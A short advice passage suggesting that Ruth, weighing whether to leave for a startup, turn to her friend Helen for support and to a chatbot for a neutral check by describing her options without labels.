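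Ruth can reduce these drawbacks by going to Helen for support and to the chatbot for a check. She can tell Helen everything, including how much she wants to leave, and let Helen be on her side. She can give the chatbot the unlabelled options and tell it about the eight months and the founder's last business, without mentioning Helen.
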